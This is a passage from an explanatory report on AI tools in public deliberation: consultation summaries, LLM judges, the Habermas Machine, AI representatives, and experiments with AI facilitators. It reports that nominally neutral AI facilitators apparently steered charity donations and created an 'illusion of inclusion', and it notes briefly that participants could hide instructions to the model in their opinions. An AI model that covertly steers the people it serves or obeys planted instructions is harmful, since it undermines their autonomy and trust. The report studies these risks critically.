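The people picked out by the two methods overlapped by less than 10%. One person who felt in the minority said they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, which is a common view. The software picked out someone who used AI to help make kombucha, but they did not think their answer was unusual. The researchers suggest that people who feel they are in the minority express themselves less confidently, which makes their opinions easier to overlook. Opinions that really are rare may be left out of summaries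 because models concentrate on common patterns.

Neither method identifies the smaller side of a disagreement. If 30% of people support tariffs and 70% oppose them, a supporter who gives the usual reasons may not feel unusual, and the software would compare that person only with other supporters. The results therefore don't show whether summaries neglect supporters as a group. They also depend on DeliberationJudge, which may miss an unusual opinion that a summary does include. Human ratings of these opinions would help to show whether it does.

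Representativeness scores do not account for how much space a rare opinion deserves. A short summary of how AI has changed people's lives can reasonably leave out kombucha, but leaving out the cost of licences on small islands would be more serious because it could change what the government decides.

### Asking one model to mark another

An organiser who can't have people check every summary may ask a second language model to rate the summaries. In the DeliberationBank study, general models received the same instructions and summaries as the human raters. Their agreement with the raters was measured as a correlation, where 1 means that the model ranks the summaries exactly as people do and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. No general model reached 0.4 on any criterion. Averaged over the criteria, the best general model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20, compared with about 0.48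 for DeliberationJudge.

Showing a model examples of human ratings helped only in some cases. With five examples, GPT-5 scored 0.37 on representativeness and 0.13 on informativeness, compared with 0.47 and 0.44 for DeliberationJudge.

Even a perfect judge might not get close to 1, since people with similar opinions can rate the same summary differently. The researchers had only one person rate each pair of opinion and summary, so they could not measure how much people agree. This makes it hard to say how far above 0.48 a judge could get.

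DeliberationJudge also did much worse on new topics. On two questions that were not in its training data, about phones in schools and flexible working, its correlations with human ratings fell to between 0.05 and 0.23. Most consultations ask about something new, so an organiser would need people to rate summaries on their own question before relying on the trained judge.

A high score from another model is therefore weak evidence that contributors would feel represented. Organisers can get better evidence by showing the draft to some of the people who responded, including people with unusual views, and asking whether it includes their points. An AI judge could still help decide which drafts or opinions people should check first, as long as people also check the summaries it scores highly.

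### Deciding the balance before writing

Organisers can also use a fixed formula to balance conflicting opinions before a language model writes the summary. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, argue that a language model usually does both jobs at once. They separated the two in a test on film reviews. A model first recorded whether each critic liked the plot, the acting and other aspects of the film. A formula then combined these judgements into the overall position that differed least from the individual reviews, and a language model put that position into prose.

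When models did both jobs, GPT-5 and one of the Qwen models handled disagreement reasonably well, but others did much worse. With the formula, weaker models scored about as well as stronger ones. The method makes the balance more predictable but does not guarantee that minority views will appear in the summary. If a formula just adds up the disagreements, seven critics who liked the plot will outweigh three who didn't. An organiser would have to choose a rule that also includes the three.

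Film reviews are also easier to break down by aspect than consultation responses. Critics tend to discuss the same few aspects, but the warning about island clinics may not fit any that the organiser chose in advance.

### What governments and assemblies report

The OECD's review, written with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, covers 50 uses of AI in public participation in 22 countries. In a policy brief with the same title, the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) counted 15 cases of "sense-making", which means analysing, grouping or summarising large amounts of text. This was the most common use, ahead of virtual assistants (nine cases) and translation (eight). Most governments were running pilots or one-off projects, and local governments were leading the use of AI in participation.

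The OECD gathered the cases from published material and describes its findings as "not generalisable". The review is therefore useful for finding out what governments have tried, but it can't show how often AI summaries work.

Most reported benefits are time savings. In 2024, the city of Cambridge, England, asked residents about design rules for its northern neighbourhoods and used an AI tool to analyse their comments. The council's consultation team estimated that this halved the time needed. The OECD reports an estimate that Consult would save £20 million and 75,000 hours a year if the UK government used it for every consultation. In a transcript on the website SayIt, an organiser of an online assembly with 45 rooms says AI produced a report the same day, a task that usually takes days.

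These savings are plausible, and the Scottish experts also said Consult had saved them time. But the Cambridge figure is the council's own estimate, and the Consult figure is a projection. None of this evidence shows how many opinions the reports missed.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that AI helped Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed use of land, a task it says would previously have been impossible for a city government. At the rate the OECD gives for UK consultations, one analyst would need about ten months to analyse 4,000 responses, or longer if they were unusually detailed, so the work would have been expensive without AI but still possible.

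WeVis, a Thai organisation that collected opinions on constitutional reform, decided not to use AI summaries. People Powered's *AI is changing citizen participation* reports that WeVis thought summaries would favour the majority and make minority views disappear. WeVis instead uses AI to help people explore everything participants said. This keeps rare opinions available, but somebody still has to look for them, and a minister who is short of time may read only the most popular ones.

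### Letting participants correct the summary

In April 2025, the peacebuilding charity Co-operation Ireland brought together 30 randomly selected residents of Derry/Londonderry for three days to discuss how to make the city safer and more inclusive. An AI tool called Echo, made by the Dutch company Dembrane, transcribed their conversations, picked out topics and helped prepare draft reports. According to Co-operation Ireland's *Voice Matters Deliberative Panel Report and Recommendations* (2025), the organisers explained how they would use the data and let participants opt out. This protects people's privacy, but the AI summary will lack the views of those who opt out unless facilitators record them another way.

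Afterwards, any interested participant could join a working group that helped shape the final report. This let them influence how it described their views, although only those willing to give more time did so. The organisers say the process shows how participation can rebuild trust and increase empathy. They had no comparison group without AI, so even if trust did increase, it isn't clear that Echo contributed.

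Published examples of participants correcting an AI summary during the event seem to be rare. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar process, in which a facilitator checks the AI's first draft and the group then revises it together. They object to giving a transcript to a language model and presenting the result to the group as "what you said". They argue that people feel more ownership of a text they have worked on, and that working on it makes them better at making decisions together. The paper offers arguments rather than an experiment, and one of its four authors runs Dembrane.

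Revising the draft in the room would let someone whose point was left out explain why it matters while everyone still remembers the discussion. But the majority could also remove points it dislikes, and people who were reluctant to disagree during the discussion may be just as reluctant to correct the summary. Organisers could reduce this pressure by accepting corrections privately and keeping disputed points in the text as minority views. The same approach could work for written consultations if organisers sent respondents a draft before officials used it.

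## Writing a statement the whole group can accept

A group statement has to be acceptable to every member, whereas a summary can list conflicting opinions. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities tested the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes group statements, in the UK. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, October 2024) reports the results. The researchers named the system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas because, in their reading, he proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

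Members of the group never talk to each other. Each person gives the machine their view in private, and the machine then proposes a text to everyone.

### How the machine writes and chooses

Suppose five people are considering whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each has five minutes to write an opinion. In the experiments, these opinions averaged 65 words. A language model trained on statements that earlier participants rated highly then reads all five and drafts 16 candidate statements.

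A second model, called a reward model, then predicts how each member would rank the drafts. It reads a member's opinion together with a draft and gives the draft a score predicting how much that member will like it, so the same draft can score high for one member and low for another. With five members and 16 drafts, it produces 80 scores, which give a predicted ranking of the drafts for each member.

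The researchers trained the reward model on earlier participants' rankings, which they split into pairs of drafts. They used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for such comparisons. If one draft scores *a* for a certain person and another scores *b*, the probability that the person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

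A voting rule combines the five predicted rankings to pick a winner. In the main experiments, the machine repeated this simulated election to produce several statements. The members then ranked those statements, and the same voting rule picked the final winner from their rankings. A wrong prediction could keep a good draft from reaching the members.

Next, each member privately criticises the winning statement. The first model drafts new candidates based on the criticisms, the original opinions and the winning statement. The machine and the members choose a winner as before, and the members then say whether they prefer the first statement or the revised one. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. The researchers stopped after one round of criticism, but a group could do more.

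*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the designers, reports that the simulated election contributed most to the members' support for the statements. Both models were versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The reward model was a small version, but it did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that had no special training for the task. Gemini 1.5 is several generations old, so this does not show that today's models would need such training. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) reports that, for a related system, people liked statements from a single plain prompt about as much as those from a more elaborate procedure.

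### How the Schulze method picks a winner

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares every pair of candidates. If one draft beats each of the others head to head, it wins. The method becomes more complicated when no draft does. For example, seven people might rank three drafts like this:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
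| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

Five of the seven prefer A to B, five prefer B to C, and four prefer C to A. Every draft loses to another, so the method also counts indirect wins. A beats B and B beats C, which gives A an indirect win over C. The strength of a chain of wins is the smallest number of votes for any win in it, so A's chain has a strength of five and outweighs C's direct win over A, which has four votes.

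A also beats B directly, with five votes. B's only route back to A is through C, and that route's weakest link has four votes. A's route to each rival is therefore stronger than the rival's route back, so A wins.

The researchers chose the Schulze method, which prevents very similar drafts from splitting the vote. One model writes all 16 drafts from the same opinions, so some may be very similar. Suppose four of seven people prefer A to B, and the model adds a near copy of A. If everyone voted only for a favourite, the four might divide evenly between the two versions, and B would win with three votes. Under the Schulze method, both versions still beat B by four votes to three, so one of them wins.

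### The comparison with human mediators

The experiments involved 5,734 people, but each result comes from a smaller number. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups. They chose one member of each group at random to be the mediator, gave that person some training, and promised a bonus for every statement that the others preferred. The others then compared the mediator's statement with one from the machine. Neither the human mediator nor the machine received any criticisms.

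Members preferred the machine's statement to the amateur mediator's 56% of the time, a modest lead. The experiment does not show how the machine compares with professional mediators. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while people took several minutes. Its statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings. Members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

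Another 155 people from outside the groups rated both kinds of statement. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less like one person's opinion and better at capturing the majority's view. Ratings of the two kinds did not differ significantly on whether they included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly.

The criticisms seem to have improved the statements. In the main experiments, 1,692 people in 349 groups completed the whole cycle, and they preferred the revised statement in 64% to 68% of their final choices. To test whether they preferred it only because they had put more work into it, the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received their criticisms. People ranked that version's statements higher.

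### Changes in people's own views

Before and after the session, members also rated their own positions on claims such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured division by subtracting the share of members on the smaller side from the share on the larger side. A group split three to two scores 20 percentage points, and one split four to one scores 60.

This score rose by about 6 to 9 points in the three main sets of groups. In a group of five, one person switching from the smaller side to the larger adds 40 points, so the average change was roughly equal to one such switch in every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups in the first set rose from 23% to 39%.

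Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their groups stayed as divided as before. The difference from the groups that rated statements is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). But the people who rated opinions also skipped the criticism stage, so some of the convergence in the other groups could come from writing criticisms rather than from reading the machine's text.

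A good statement may bring people together whether a person or an AI writes it. In the experiment with human mediators, views converged to a similar extent in the rounds where the person's statement beat the machine's.

Members may have changed their minds or just conformed. They gave their ratings privately and never met, so they had less reason to pretend than the students in Asch's experiments. But the minority could still learn what most people thought from a text that presented the group's position. When members disagreed at the start, the larger side grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the smaller side in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no sign that groups shown more statements leaning towards the majority moved further in that direction, as would be expected if people were simply following the text. The final survey came immediately after the session, so it cannot show whether the new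 views lasted.

### A representative sample

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. To test the machine on a more typical group, the researchers had the Sortition Foundation, which recruits members for citizens' assemblies, select 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. In April and May 2023, they covered nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions. The groups again became less divided, and members endorsed the statements about as strongly as in the earlier experiments.

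Because all the groups discussed the same questions, the researchers could also check whether the groups' opinions moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, initially the minority view in the sample, rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not move.

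The machine could produce such shifts if its statements favoured one side. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards a position when more of the machine's statements for them leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. This is somewhat reassuring, but an analysis of this size could have missed a weak relationship. Every group used the machine, so the experiment cannot show how opinions would have changed without it.

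The sessions imitated only part of a citizens' assembly, since participants did not hear from experts or go through a fact-finding stage. The machine does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement.

### Measuring the minority's influence

Tessler and colleagues also measured how much the minority in a disagreement influenced the group statement. They used text embeddings, which represented the meaning of each text as 768 numbers. The DeliberationBank study used the same kind of representation to identify unusual opinions.

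For each question, the researchers embedded two short answers, for example one agreeing that taxes should go up and one disagreeing, and used the line between the two embeddings as a scale from "no" to "yes". They then placed every opinion and group statement on this scale. The positions of the opinions had a correlation of 0.64 with people's own ratings, so the scale captured much of what people thought but also missed a good deal.

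Finally, the researchers found the mix of opinions that best accounted for the position of the statements. Suppose the majority's opinions average 0.8 on the scale, the minority's average 0.2, and the statement is at 0.62. The statement is three tenths of the way from the majority to the minority, so the minority has a weight of 0.3. The researchers estimated these weights across many groups at once and averaged them.

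Minority members made up 29% of their groups on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The researchers suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which leads the minority to criticise it, and that the revision then moves towards the minority's view.

This method measures only how far a text leans towards "yes" or "no". A statement on the voting age could sit halfway between the two sides without mentioning any of the minority's reasons, or include an important minority concern and still lean strongly towards the majority. In their 2026 paper, the designers call the measure imperfect because a good compromise may reframe the question instead of falling between the original opinions.

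### When the majority gets its way

The Schulze method does not guarantee a minority any influence. Suppose three members rank the drafts A, B, C, and the other two rank them C, B, A. A beats each rival by three votes to two and wins, even though two members rank it last and nobody ranks B last. The average minority weight of 0.36 does not rule out such cases, because the average would be the same if minorities had a weight of 0.72 in half the groups and none in the other half.

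Tessler and colleagues replied in 2026 that the voting rule is separate from the language models, so people can see how it counts votes and designers can replace it with one that gives minorities more say. Researchers tried several formulas in an earlier version of the system, including one that considers only the least satisfied member. Another option is the proportional veto core, which lets members block a statement if enough of them object.

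A different rule would help only if the minority had a draft worth voting for. The machine avoided exact duplicates among its 16 drafts, but nothing else ensured that they covered the range of opinions. The designers say that the drafts should ideally reflect the group's mix of views, and that some could lean more towards one side.

The reward model can also put some people at a disadvantage. If it wrongly predicts the preferences of members who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views, their votes in the simulated election will be wrong. The designers suggest showing members their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. This seems useful, but each member would have to check a ranking of 16 similar texts, and people who find it hard to write an opinion may find this hard too.

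Members can also manipulate the process by exaggerating their views or by hiding instructions to the model in their text. Rankings limit the benefit of exaggeration, since a person who hates a draft can only rank it last. But a false opinion can still affect what the model writes. The designers acknowledge that they assume people are sincere, and that some may learn to manipulate the machine with repeated use.

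### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some philosophers question the aim of producing agreement at all. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can help people deliberate but raises concerns about machine-generated consensus, including what kind of agreement it is and how morally inclusive it is.

Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the designers misread Habermas. On his reading, Habermas thinks people should enter a discussion willing to reach agreement, but does not require them to reach it. Habermas even calls consensus "unattainable" and expects every decision to remain open to challenge. But the machine always ends with a group statement, so a group cannot conclude that its members' positions are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández also objects that members never have to justify their views to each other, and that the machine adds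 up their preferences when deliberation should help them work out what to prefer.

The experiments partly answer this criticism. People's preferences did change, and in 30% of rounds members reported that their view had moved closer to the group's. But the experiments don't show whether their views changed because they had found a better argument.

The machine's designers, Tessler and colleagues, also use "common ground" in a weaker sense than Palomo Hernández suggests. Their 2026 paper defines it as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. A statement could include both a point the group agrees on and one it disagrees on, giving the group an agenda for its next discussion. Members might also endorse a statement because they consider the process fair. The designers describe the machine's texts as proposals that people can reject.

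This is a reasonable defence of what such a system could do, but the tested version selects drafts by how much members are likely to agree with them. It may therefore choose a vague sentence that everyone can accept over an accurate description of their dispute. In a debate about the voting age, for example, it could select "young people deserve a voice in politics", which leaves the question unanswered.

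One way to avoid this pressure is to write several statements. Revel and Pénigaud describe generative social choice, which writes a set of statements to represent different parts of a group. With 100 people and five statements, the method is meant to give any 20 people who share a view a statement that represents them. Revel and Pénigaud also argue that governments should use AI-written group positions to see where people might agree, not to settle decisions.

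### What people miss by not talking

Members of the five-person group could agree on a statement about the voting age and still think poorly of each other. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that deliberation should also build trust, empathy and respect, and that friction helps people understand each other's values. He points out that the *Science* study did not measure how participants' attitudes towards each other changed, so the machine may have found wording they could all accept without easing the tension between them.

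The designers largely accept this criticism. In 2026 they acknowledged that digital exchanges lack many of the social benefits of meeting in person, and that agreed policies may be harder to carry out if people don't trust each other. They also see advantages in keeping people apart, because members may be more honest when nobody can judge them. In surveys after the experiments, participants usually said they had influenced the outcome and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

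These answers are encouraging, but they are about the process, not the other people in it. The designers also cite participants' good ratings of Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform. People on that platform talk to each other by video, so their ratings are weak evidence about a process in which members only write to a machine.

How much this matters depends on what the group will do next. Colleagues who have to work together after choosing a team leader probably need more than a statement they can all accept. Thousands of strangers advising a government may never meet again, and most would have had no chance to talk to each other anyway.

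### From five people to a thousand

The designers hope that the machine will serve very large groups. The experiments included no more than five opinions per statement, but current language models can process thousands at once. Tessler and colleagues warn that a statement written to satisfy so many people might have little content. It would also be hard to check against all the opinions, so they propose working in stages. For example, a thousand people would form 100 groups of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each group. It would then combine these statements ten at a time, and merge the ten results into one.

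People could check the text at every stage, since no step involves more than ten opinions or statements. However, a minority's objections could disappear early. If 300 of the 1,000 people oppose a plan and are evenly spread, each group of ten has three opponents. If every group's statement leaves out their objections, the next stage receives no sign that 300 people object. The designers say this approach still needs testing.

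Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a way to detect such losses. The software would link each clause of a statement to the contributions that seem to have shaped it. It would then remove a contribution and generate the clause again to check whether the wording changes. Every statement would have to name an unresolved conflict and include at least one minority criticism. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresent them, and those with less common views could make more challenges. Humans would have the final vote.

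Tracing individual clauses would show whether a particular minority had influenced a particular statement, which the average weights from the *Science* study cannot show. But the design is untested, and a language model can word the same idea differently each time it writes, so a clause could change even if the missing contribution had not mattered.

### AI representatives that write and vote

People who use the Habermas Machine still have to write opinions, read drafts and rank them. Habermolt, a public website, gives most of this work to AI representatives. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 representatives by May 2026.

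A representative first interviews its user and records their views in a written profile. It can then join deliberations on its own, at intervals the user chooses. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a group statement if an important position seems to be missing, and ranks all the statements. The Schulze method picks the winner from these rankings.

A deliberation has no fixed end. When a new statement appears, the software puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the representatives reconsider. It recalculates the winner after every change. Users can edit their profile, opinions and rankings at any time, and a weekly email shows them the recent action that seems most likely to misrepresent them.

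The representatives' opinions were suspiciously similar. Low and colleagues compared the embeddings of opinions within each deliberation, on a scale where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Similarity averaged 0.745 for opinions that representatives wrote on their own and 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the specific topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer profiles did not make opinions more distinctive.

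One explanation is that the language model fills gaps in a profile with its own usual answer. If so, an unusual view can be lost before anyone proposes a statement or votes, and no voting rule can recover it. But only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people interviewed may have held more varied views to begin with.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways to produce a group statement, using opinions from ten deliberations. Two language models evaluated the statements. To measure representativeness, they judged whether a statement suited each user better than one from a single plain prompt. To measure practicality, they rated from 1 to 5 how close it came to a policy a government could carry out. The table shows four of the methods.

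| Method | Wins on representativeness (GPT / Claude as judge) | Practicality (GPT / Claude as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's winner under the Schulze method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Same rankings, counted with the Bradley–Terry model | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| One prompt asking for a specific statement | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One plain prompt (the baseline) | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |

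The researchers conclude that designers have to choose between representative statements and practical ones, because naming a deadline or a responsible body gives people something to disagree with. GPT's ratings support this much more strongly than Claude's. GPT rated the specific statement as much less representative than the plain one, while Claude rated it as almost as representative as Habermolt's winner and far more practical. No users judged the statements in this comparison, so it is unclear which model was more accurate.

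Changing the voting rule made little difference when the rankings stayed the same. What the representatives write, and how accurately their profiles describe their users, may matter more. Users can correct both, but of the 91 people whose representatives ran on Habermolt's own system and had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Correcting a profile affects only future contributions. The representative's earlier opinions still count in every deliberation it has already joined.

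## How a facilitator can change a decision while seeming neutral

A facilitator's influence is harder to notice in a live discussion, where its recaps and questions become part of the conversation, than in a draft group statement, which members can read and reject. Steering means that the mediator, rather than the members' own exchange, shifts what the group decides. The main evidence that an AI facilitator can steer a group, even when told to stay neutral, comes from two Google DeepMind experiments in which people divided real money among charities.

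### The charity experiments

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* describes both experiments, which took place in November 2025. They had 879 participants, with 33 people counted twice because they took part twice. Participants chatted by text in groups of three, under animal names such as Lion and Goose. Each group completed three rounds, with three different charities in each. In every round, members first divided a budget among the charities on their own, then talked for five minutes and divided it again. The average of their final answers became the group's decision.

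The researchers donated $7,200 based on these decisions and told participants that groups with more agreement would count for more. Every group therefore had a reason to agree, with or without a facilitator.

The first experiment (204 people) compared three small, fast models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini). Each model facilitated one round per group, with a short prompt to help the group agree on an exact split. The second experiment (675 people) used only Gemini. Each group had one round with a summarising facilitator, one with a principle-guided facilitator and one with none. The summariser was instructed to recap views and point out overlaps without suggesting amounts. The principle-guided facilitator stepped in when it detected one of six listed problems, such as members agreeing without giving reasons or one person dominating.

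### Agreement and inclusion

The table shows averages per round in the second experiment.

| | No facilitator | Summarising | Principle-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before discussion (0–100) | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Agreement after discussion (0–100) | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Messages from members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality of messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Words from members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
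| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The agreement score is a rescaled version of Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that compares the differences between members' answers with the differences expected by chance. Chance-level agreement scores 25, and identical answers score 100. If three members divide the money 50/30/20, 40/40/20 and 60/20/20, their group scores 78.

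Neither facilitator raised agreement significantly, because members already finished with a perfect score in at least half of the rounds without a facilitator. The researchers suggest instead that groups often agreed from the start, but the average starting score was only about 51.

This is only part of the explanation, because a quarter of the rounds without a facilitator ended at 72 or below, and the weaker rounds were no better with one. The bottom quarter ended at 69 or below with the summariser and at 57 or below with the principle-guided facilitator. The problem the principle-guided facilitator detected most often was agreement without reasons, so it may have slowed some groups down when they had only five minutes.

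The first experiment cannot show whether facilitation helps groups agree, since every round had a facilitator.

Participants still tended to prefer having a facilitator. In explaining why, 90 of those who preferred the summariser and 106 of those who preferred the principle-guided version mentioned inclusion. One wrote that it "made sure everyone was heard". But the inequality of turns barely changed, and members sent about one message fewer per round. The summariser wrote more than the three members combined. In the first experiment, GPT-5 mini wrote 579 words per round while the members wrote 100 between them, and participants preferred it to Haiku, which wrote less than half as much.

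In the survey, people felt as well heard without a facilitator as with one, which suggests that this "illusion of inclusion", as the researchers call it, was limited. The praise came from participants explaining why they liked a facilitator, and they may have named something it visibly did, such as asking a quiet member for an opinion. The researchers say that participants trusted the process more with a facilitator, but the survey didn't measure trust, and average satisfaction was 4.5 in all three conditions.

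Members also participated fairly evenly without a facilitator, averaging five messages each with a typical spread of about 1.5. The principle-guided facilitator identified uneven participation in only about a sixth of the cases where it found a problem. These experiments are therefore a weak test of whether a facilitator can help when one person dominates.

### Less money for one charity

The facilitators seem to have had more effect on where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the principle-guided facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summariser. The larger drop was about a sixth of an equal share of a round (33.3%). The charity received $712 from the second experiment. A rough calculation that counts all groups equally suggests it would have received about $65 more if no group had used a facilitator.

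In the first experiment, groups with Gemini gave more to the International Fund for Animal Welfare (IFAW) than groups without AI. This comparison is less reliable because the groups without AI came from the second experiment and had different members.

An overall agreement score cannot detect this kind of change, because three people who all choose 40/30/30 agree as much as three who all choose 30/40/30. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a game where pairs repeatedly described an abstract shape. Groups with 12.5% AI agents and groups with 75% converged about equally strongly, but the 12.5% groups settled on descriptions with words like "rabbit" and "sit", while the 75% groups settled on words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical". The agents were players rather than facilitators, and only three of them took part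 in the 12.5% condition, but the result shows why researchers need to record what a group agrees on.

### How repeating a number could move a group

The researchers attribute the charity result to facilitators repeating members' proposals, including unusual ones. A repeated figure can become an anchor, a number that later judgements stay close to. It may also seem more legitimate when a neutral party repeats it.

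Suppose two members want to give a charity 35% and the third wants to give it 10%. The average is about 27%. If the facilitator says that proposals range from 10% to 35% and asks about a midpoint, the group may settle on 22.5%. This gives the member with the unusual view half the influence instead of a third, even though the facilitator has not invented a number or taken a side. One of the examples of good facilitation in the summariser's prompt was a suggestion to look for a midpoint.

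In six experiments, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues showed that people also overestimate how widely a group shares an opinion when one member keeps repeating it (*Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, 2007). This happened even when participants knew that all the repetitions came from one person.

One of the published chats shows how this might work. Bear proposed giving 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to one that houses orphans. Alligator had given half to each animal charity but added "I can definitely change". Gemini restated both proposals and pointed out that Alligator's would leave the orphans with nothing. Bear then offered to raise each animal charity's share to 50%, and Gemini asked whether everyone was comfortable with 50/50/0. Gemini repeated that split in each of its next three messages, and the group accepted it.

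The group might have reached the same decision without Gemini, since all three members preferred the animal charities. Gemini also asked twice whether anyone wanted to give something to the orphans. Even when repetition comes before a decision, a transcript cannot show what the group would have decided without it.

A facilitator might also steer by offering options or by drawing attention to one member's proposal. GPT-5 mini began one discussion by offering three splits of its own, and one member simply answered "option b". In a round about the Global Fund for Women, three members initially gave it 60%, 45% and 40%. One of them then suggested dividing the money more equally while still prioritising women and the forest. The principle-guided facilitator called this "an interesting principle" and asked the others to respond to it. It repeated no figure, but the proposal it highlighted would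 probably have given the charity less. The other two members still wanted women to be the top priority when time ran out.

### How strong the evidence is

The researchers had planned to study agreement, preferences and conversation patterns. They call the analysis of individual charities exploratory, and they did not choose the number of groups with it in mind. Nine charities and two facilitators allow 18 comparisons with the groups that had no facilitator. If the facilitators had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result below the usual threshold of p = 0.05 would be about 60%.

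The result for the Global Fund for Women is stronger, with p < 0.001. It would pass even a strict correction for 18 comparisons, which lowers the significance threshold to about 0.003. Picking the most striking charity is not enough to explain the result.

How the researchers counted observations matters more. Each group discussed each charity once, so about 75 groups discussed the Global Fund for Women in each condition. The researchers used a t-test, which assumes that observations are independent, but people who have just agreed on a split give nearly the same answer. If the researchers counted the 225 people in each condition separately, the test would overstate the certainty of the result. In the extreme case, where all three members of every group gave identical answers, a reported p-value of 0.001 would correspond to about 0.06.

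The drops under the two facilitators also aren't independent evidence, because the researchers compared both with the same groups that had no facilitator. If those groups happened to like the Global Fund for Women unusually well, both facilitators would appear to reduce its share. The analysis compared final allocations between conditions without adjusting for what members had wanted before they talked.

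The evidence that anchoring was the mechanism is weaker still. The researchers found larger shifts for charities on which people disagreed more, which they take as a sign of anchoring. But averages also vary more by chance when individual answers vary more, so the same pattern could appear without any steering. They linked restating mainly to the summariser, yet the larger drop happened with the principle-guided facilitator. Anchoring on unusual proposals also doesn't explain why the money moved in one direction, because across 75 groups some members would presumably have proposed unusually large amounts for the charity and others unusually small ones.

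The facilitators plausibly affected some decisions, since they wrote so much of each conversation. But the experiments are not enough to establish a bias against this particular charity, or to show that repeating members' numbers caused one.

### Testing the cause directly

An older experiment with human moderators shows how researchers could test this. In Spada and Vreeland's *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2013), 107 Yale students voted on the coursework for their class. They first discussed the options in 24 small groups, unaware that they were in an experiment. Each group had a moderator who read three short statements, and the researchers randomly decided whether these were neutral or favoured one option.

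With a neutral moderator, 17% of students voted to write one short and one long paper instead of three short ones. Support was about 20 percentage points higher when the moderator argued for that option. In a second vote, on exams, moderators who argued for the unpopular option reduced support for the popular one by a similar amount. The votes were binding, so students had a reason to take them seriously. However, the analysis treated students as independent even though each moderator addressed a whole group, so the results are less certain than they look.

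These moderators openly took sides, unlike the charity facilitators. But Spada and Vreeland also tested something closer to neutral facilitation, in which some groups had to let everyone speak before anyone spoke twice and limit each turn to one minute. In the first discussion, this rule raised support for the less popular option by about 17 points, whatever the moderator said. It had no significant effect in the second. If the first result is real, a rule that only manages turns can also change a decision, possibly by giving the minority a better hearing.

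To confirm the charity result, researchers would have to predict, before collecting data, that facilitators reduce support for the Global Fund for Women. They would compare changes from members' private starting positions, treat each group as one observation, and include enough groups to detect a shift of a few points.

A separate test could check whether the facilitator influences decisions by repeating figures. Members write down their preferred splits before they talk, so the software could pick one member at random and have the facilitator repeat that person's figures. If final decisions moved towards the chosen member's figures more than towards the others', repetition would be the cause. Some groups could have a facilitator that asks the same questions but never repeats a number, to show whether designers can avoid the problem by keeping figures out of the recaps.

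### When an AI tries to persuade

The charity facilitators had no instructions to favour a cause. Two recent studies show how much AI can influence people when instructed to, although both tested one-on-one conversations with an AI, not group discussions.

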